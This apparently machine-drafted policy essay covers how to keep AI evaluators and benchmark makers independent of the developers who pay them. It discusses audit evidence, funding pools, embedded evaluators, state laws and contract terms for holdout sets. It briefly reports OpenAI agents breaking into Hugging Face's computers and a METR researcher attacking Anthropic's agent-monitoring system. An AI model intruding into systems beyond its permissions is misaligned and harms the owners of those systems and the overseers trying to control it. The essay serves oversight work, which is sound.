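Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Their readings clustered just below the legal limit. Across all the pollutants, they wrongly passed about 29% of readings, and the new system cut false passes by about 80%. Factories audited under the new system also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

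Disclosing who paid the auditors could not have helped here, because the regulator already knew that the factories did. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. A central pool without the repeat visits might have achieved much less.

### How far the evidence carries over

The 27% should not be applied to benchmark scores. A drug company usually pays for a trial of its own product, while a benchmark's sponsor pays for a test that its competitors will also use. A fixed answer key leaves less room to interpret results favorably, and anyone can rerun a public benchmark. The closest parallel to a company's drug trial is a developer testing its own model, choosing the set-up and announcing the result, as OpenAI did when it reported that o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath.

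The Gujarat audits are a better guide to dangerous-capability evaluations, because a factory owner wants a pollution reading just under the limit and an AI developer may want a score just under the level that would require costly safeguards. The Indian auditors also depended on being hired again, as paid AI evaluators do. But the auditors were making up readings, and nobody has shown that any AI evaluator makes up results. Assigning evaluators at random is also harder when only a handful of organisations can do the work, and repeating a test requires access to the same version of the model.

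Both studies suggest that naming the sponsor is necessary but not enough. Someone other than the sponsor should make the choices that affect the result, and someone should check a sample of the work.

### AEF-1

AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, is the closest thing AI evaluators have to a professional standard. Conrad Stosz, a former acting director of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and colleagues wrote it in late 2025 for the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. According to Dave and colleagues, it covers model access, payment that depends on results, and recusal.

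The access conditions respond to a common complaint. Developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, as Adan and colleagues note, and researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* cites AEF-1 on two further problems: developers withhold information about how a system works, and they demand results so fast that evaluators can't be confident in them. A minimum standard gives an evaluator a reason to refuse a two-day test, or at least to report that it fell short.

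A ban on payment that depends on results stops a developer from offering a bonus for a reassuring report. But neither this ban nor Apollo Research's similar rule removes the pressure to win future contracts, which was the main problem in Gujarat.

Under the recusal rule, people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly hold shares in it. This rule is clear and easy to apply. It would have excluded many safety employees who own their employer's stock, but it would not have covered Dan Hendrycks's advisory posts at xAI and Scale AI, for which he took no equity. It also does not cover someone who hopes to work for the developer next year.

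Publication has caused the most trouble in practice, but Dave and colleagues don't list it. *Key Institutional Considerations* notes more broadly that people increasingly agree on the conditions evaluators need, but have done little work on the institutions that would secure them. AEF-1 applies to evaluations, so a nonprofit will need other guidance on who should own a commissioned benchmark.

Support for the standard comes mainly from evaluators. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the page for the launch event, lists speakers from Transluce, METR, RAND, SecureBio and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and none from a frontier developer. Speaking at a launch doesn't commit an organisation to follow the standard in every contract. Evaluation reports would give useful evidence of adoption if each one stated which conditions the developer met.

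### What the developers say they want

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, describes three kinds of third-party assessment. Outsiders can confirm a developer's results by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning. They can try different methods to see whether the conclusions hold up. Or they can supply expertise the developer lacks, for instance by designing a biology test for the company's own use.

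In the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, this last category, supplying expertise, is more about adding to a developer's internal capacity than checking its claims. FrontierMath was partly work of this kind, because OpenAI bought problems that it could use privately, but the public took the benchmark for an independent check. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) similarly calls evaluators under contract "second-party" and reserves "third-party" for outsiders. It also asks developers to promise not to sue outside researchers who test their systems in good faith.

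The two forums differ most on how much control developers should have over assessments. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, and expects developers to decide when and how deeply to involve them. It wants assessors to exercise independent judgement but sets no terms for payment or recusal, and leaves funding to later work. It also lets a company's own staff carry out some "third-party" methods if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests.

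Some of its caution is reasonable. It points out that repeating a test exactly requires a nearly identical model, the original prompts and the scoring rules, and that sharing these can expose trade secrets. Epoch's trouble comparing its o3 result with OpenAI's supports the point about replication. But if the developer decides what information is necessary, it can also limit which questions an outsider can ask.

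### Paying from a common pool

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that developers pay into a fund that selects and pays the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion. They compare these amounts to the audit fees of large American companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would have to move to a different developer after a set period.

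Paying assessors from a shared fund deals with their fear of losing the next contract, because a developer could no longer withhold it. Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and overlooked signs of fraud. They want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund. But companies would contribute voluntarily, so a developer that disliked the fund's choices could stop paying. The assessors would still depend on the goodwill of the whole industry, which is better than depending on one company but falls short of independence.

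*Key Institutional Considerations* would make the payments compulsory and keep both companies and evaluators out of the fund's management. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan for each test. The fund would reject inadequate plans before comparing prices, and would pay at agreed stages whatever the result. A developer could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or lack of expertise, but could not choose a replacement. Part of the budget would pay for repeat tests that neither the sponsor nor the original evaluator could block, and a separate oversight body would inspect a random sample of completed work. This proposal is much closer to the Gujarat system than a pool alone would be. Some of the paper's authors come from organisations that evaluate AI and might receive some of the money, so they have an interest in the plan too.

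In some other fields, companies help pay for reviews and research they don't control. Drug companies pay fees that fund the US drug regulator's review of their products. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from the motor industry and the US Environmental Protection Agency, and keeps the committee that reviews research separate from its sponsors. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions, shows the weakness of a voluntary arrangement. Meta put $130 million in a trust and can't take the money back, but the board can't continue unless Meta adds more.

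A pool would also have suited FrontierMath. If four developers had each paid a quarter of the cost, none would have had an obvious claim to the answers. But OpenAI's competitors might have refused to pay, and Epoch would then have had to raise the money from donors or write fewer problems.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators a continuing place inside the company, with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two short, earlier trials of the idea. In March, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety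 nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI after its agents had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators could not question the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues recommend much stronger terms. They would give evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, and require developers to explain any refusal. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. Developers could remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the missing material affected the conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum has also endorsed embedded assessments and set out some minimum conditions for them.

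Nobody outside an AI company can check whether it trained on a benchmark's problems, so Epoch could not verify OpenAI's promise not to train on FrontierMath. An embedded evaluator with access to training data and records of test runs could search for the problems and count how often the company had scored unfinished models on them. This would address both contamination and hill-climbing, at least for problems the evaluator was allowed to look for.

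Sharing an office could bias evaluators, who often already know the developer's staff socially and have similar ideas about AI. Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period in the contract, mainly to protect the company's secrets. A delay before an evaluator may take a job with the developer would also protect the public's interest.

Progress since September has been mixed. Within a week of Amodei's promise, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation. American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Under the same principle, Accenture would have to give up any consulting for Anthropic, or at least disclose it. In mid-October Reuters reported a dispute over how much evaluators could publish. Two days later Anthropic said it would provide "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks",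 which leaves open who decides what is enough. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic came out in November with its overall conclusions intact but much of the best evidence removed.

### What California and Illinois require

Four American states passed laws on independent checks of AI in 2026, according to *Key Institutional Considerations*. Connecticut started a pilot programme in which the state can approve up to five verification organisations, and Virginia commissioned a study of whether such organisations would be useful. The laws in California and Illinois cover auditors' independence in more detail. California's SB 813 lets organisations apply to a state agency for recognition as independent verifiers of AI. Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods. Organisations that want the title must obtain it by 2028, but no developer has to hire one. A companion law, AB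 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have an annual audit of how they manage catastrophic risks from 2028. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. But each developer still hires its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. If "financially independent" comes to rule out shares and consulting fees but still lets an auditor earn most of its income from one developer's audits, the main source of pressure on auditors will remain.

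None of these laws regulates who may pay for a capability benchmark. They could still affect benchmarks indirectly, because an auditor who relies on a test will have to explain why its results deserve trust. The Illinois audits have not begun, so there is no evidence yet on how well they work.

### What a private holdout can add

Changing who pays does not stop a developer from training on leaked questions, so a benchmark also needs a technical safeguard, usually a private holdout set. The *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, run by the American government's standards institute, NIST, tests volunteered models on unseen data in a closed environment. This is safer than sending secret questions to a model on its developer's servers, as Epoch often has to do. Testing a commercial model this way, however, would require the developer to let a copy run outside its own servers.

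The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in a post summarised by the UK AI Security Institute, recommends that evaluators publish what a test is for and how it works, and withhold only sensitive material such as questions about weapons. Outsiders can then criticise the design even if they can't see every question.

The October 2026 simulation by Dave and colleagues gives a reason to choose the private questions carefully. They ran an artificial market with six developers, an evaluator and 51 groups of customers for 40 rounds, using language models to plan for the developers, funders and regulator. They then compared the models' scores on each of 13 benchmarks with how well the models met the needs of the relevant customers. When the evaluator used only private holdouts instead of public questions, the gap between the two narrowed on 10 benchmarks. It widened in all ten runs on the other three, which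 tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model scores 40 on knowledge and 80 on reasoning. A public medical test gives knowledge 70% of the weight and reasoning 30%, so the model gets 52. If doctors need the skills in those proportions, 52 is the right score. Now suppose the private holdout questions happen to weight the skills equally. The model gets 60 on them, which is less accurate. On a public test with the weights reversed, the model would get 68. If that test's users needed both skills equally, switching to the same private questions would lower the score to 60 and remove the error.

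The result depends heavily on the assumptions the researchers built into the simulation. They decided how the private questions would differ from the public ones, and did not check whether any real benchmark differs in that way. In the runs where simple rules replaced the language models, nearly all the change came from scoring the same abilities with different weights, and very little came from developers improving different skills. So the simulation provides almost no evidence about whether secrecy makes developers behave better.

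The consistent widening disappeared when the simulated private questions had the same weights as the public ones. This is another reason, along with the one from FrontierMath's holdout, to draw the private questions at random from a finished collection.

### Terms for a new benchmark

Suppose a nonprofit wants to build 400 difficult tasks for AI agents and a developer offers to pay. Writing and reviewing the tasks costs $2,000 each, or $800,000 in total. The figures are invented, but they make it possible to see what independence would cost. A contract that met the rules above might begin with the money:

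> Sponsors pay in full before testing begins, and no payment depends on a score. No developer provides more than a quarter of the budget. The maker names every sponsor and the amount each gives in its first announcement, and gives every task writer the same information before work starts.

The main drawback of limiting each developer to a quarter of the budget is delay. The project needs about $1 million, including running costs and checks, so at least four developers must contribute up to $250,000 each, or a charity must make up the difference. If only two developers agree, donors must supply at least half of the budget. A smaller benchmark would not help, because two developers paying for all of it would still exceed the limit. Without donors, the maker has to relax the limit or give up the project. Naming the sponsors has almost no drawbacks, as Epoch's public list of clients shows, although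 some task writers may decline once they know who is paying.

> The maker owns the tasks, answers and grading software. Sponsors receive no private copy and cannot restrict which models the maker tests.

This removes much of what a sponsor might want to buy, so a developer could reasonably offer less or pay for a private test instead. The maker also becomes responsible for corrections and storage for as long as the benchmark is in use.

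> When the collection is complete, the maker publishes 100 tasks chosen at random and keeps 300 private. The maker runs every model itself. Developers may not keep or train on the private tasks, and will let an independent evaluator check their records. Outside experts solve 40 randomly chosen tasks again before release.

If each attempt costs $5 and every model attempts all 400 tasks three times, testing 20 models a year costs $120,000. Solving 40 tasks again at $1,000 each adds $40,000, or 5% of the cost of writing the benchmark. If a tenth of the benchmark's answers were wrong, this check would have only about a 1% chance of missing every error. Developers can't study their models' failures on the private tasks, which slows hill-climbing but also makes it harder for them to notice a broken grader. For a model that solves about half the tasks, only a gap of about 11 points or more between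 the public and private scores would be clear evidence of a leak. Checking developers' records therefore matters because smaller leaks may not show up in the scores, but developers' agreement to this check is probably the hardest promise to obtain.

> The benchmark's maker chooses the models and settings, and publishes every completed test of a released model within 30 days. The model's developer has ten days to correct factual errors and ask for sensitive details to be removed. The report states whether anything is missing and whether the omission affects the conclusion. People who hold shares in a tested developer, or whose immediate family does, may not select tasks, settle disputed answers or decide what to publish.

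A developer may respond by refusing access before release, and the first independent score will then arrive after the launch. The recusal rule will exclude some of the most qualified people, because former employees of AI companies often can't sell their shares for some time. A small organisation might have to hire one more reviewer to replace them. METR gives up more money than that by refusing all payment from developers.

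Few sponsors will accept every term. Ownership is the best term for a benchmark maker to concede, provided that the maker alone holds the private answers and keeps the right to publish. OpenAI owned FrontierMath, but Epoch could still report that the released o3 had solved only 10% of it. A sponsor that insists on approving the results should get a private consulting report instead of a public score with the benchmark maker's name on it.
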